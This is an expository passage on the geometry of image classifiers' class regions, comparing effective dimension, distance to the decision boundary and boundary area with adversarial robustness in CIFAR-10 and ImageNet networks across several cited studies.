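Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71%, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and people could recognise the animals in those samples. ImageNet networks showed the same trend, and samples from the more robust ones contained textures and parts of objects.

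The squared distance from the starting noise to the class region rose as the ratio fell, up to about 600. Salvatore and colleagues treat this as a second successful prediction, but both measurements come from the same search. The ratio stays near d if the search hardly changes the noise, and falls if the search has to move every image a long way towards the same class, because the images then become more alike.

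Adversarial training could produce all of these results by making the score change more slowly as the input moves. Attacking a photograph would then take a larger perturbation, and so would turning noise into an input that the network confidently labels "deer". The lower dimension would be a side effect of what made the network robust.

The measurements also differed somewhat between networks. Robust networks average only 60% to 70% confidence on test images they label correctly, so inputs that reach the 0.9 threshold are unusually extreme for them. For some of the more robust networks, the search worked only with added noise or momentum, and it failed for one class in each of two networks.

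Effective dimension does not determine robustness, and a classifier can be as robust as possible even when its class regions have high effective dimension. For example, in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, one class could lie on the flat sheet where the last coordinate is 0 and the other on the sheet where it is 1. A flat boundary halfway between the sheets is as robust as possible, and each class region is half of the cube, with a participation ratio of about 3,071.

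The opposite case is a standard CIFAR-10 network modified to give all classes equal probability on any input more than 2 away from every real image. Its class regions would lie close to the images, and their participation ratio would probably be near that of real images. But the usual attacks move an image by at most 1.74, so they would succeed exactly as often as before, despite the lower dimension.

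### Random slices

The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured class regions without starting from noise and found a different relationship with robustness. It took random flat slices through a training image from outside the target class, and searched each slice for an input that the network gave at least a 50% probability of belonging to the target class.

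Two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least d, so the dimension of the smallest slice in which the search reliably succeeds estimates the region's codimension. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000. This supports the claim that class regions extend in most directions. But a linear classifier's regions would also have an effective dimension close to the maximum, because almost any line eventually crosses a flat boundary.

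Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions made fewer errors on images with added random noise and on a benchmark that covers 15 kinds of corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also gave higher dimensions. The exception to the link between higher dimension and better performance was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so its results do not contradict the 2026 correlation, but they do show that a high effective dimension is not a defect in itself.

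### Distance to the boundary in many directions

The distance from real images to the decision boundary is more directly relevant to attacks. Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions. The next table gives the share of images whose label changed within a given ℓ2 length along the first and tenth of these directions. The adversarially trained network had trained on perturbations of length up to 0.5.

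| Length | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the ordinary network, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change of 0.5 was enough to cause misclassification. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther away in all ten directions and made it flatter. But a perturbation four times the training radius still caused misclassification for most images, even along the tenth direction.

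These directions are far from typical. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* found that the success of an ℓ2 attack confined to s randomly chosen coordinates depends on ε√(s/d). By that rule, an attack confined to 50 random coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image would need to be about eight times as long as an unrestricted one.

The 50 directions also point to a limit of the linear explanation. If a ten-class classifier were linear, a search that always took the shortest perturbation perpendicular to those already found would find at most nine directions, ignoring limits on pixel values. Each direction would account for one of the nine score differences that determine the label, and moving perpendicular to all nine would leave the label unchanged. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, which suggests that the boundaries of real networks bend. Their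 direct measurements of curvature support this.

The evidence is weaker for directions between these. The average distance to the boundary along random combinations of s directions grew more slowly than s, but the distance to a flat boundary would also grow more slowly, in proportion to √s. The averages also leave out combinations that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which were as many as 60% of the combinations for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one.

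### Are the off-manifold directions really unconstrained?

Ordinary training never evaluates a network's output on noise. Standard networks give confident labels to slightly altered noise, as one would expect if nothing constrains their output there. The data and the network's design still influence its behaviour far from any training image, though they do not make that behaviour correct. When Fort and colleagues trained two ResNets from different random starting weights, the class regions had nearly the same effective dimensions, and training on shuffled labels lowered those dimensions. In directions where the data vary only a little, vulnerability may also reflect unfinished learning, as *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* argues.

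Measurements of the decision boundary's area also suggest that ordinary training affects the space around the data. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the boundary's (d − 1)-dimensional area near training images. For small t, the points within distance t of a surface fill a volume of about 2t times the surface's area. They therefore drew 100,000 random points from small cubes around the training images and counted how many changed label under a single-step attack of at most 0.003 per pixel. The count is a lower bound because the attack can miss a nearby boundary.

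Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary's area near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. Almost all random points in these cubes lie off the image manifold, so changing the dropout rate in ordinary training evidently changed the boundary there. The researchers did not measure robust accuracy, and a smaller boundary area does not guarantee robustness, since a flat boundary close to the images has little area but leaves them all open to attack.
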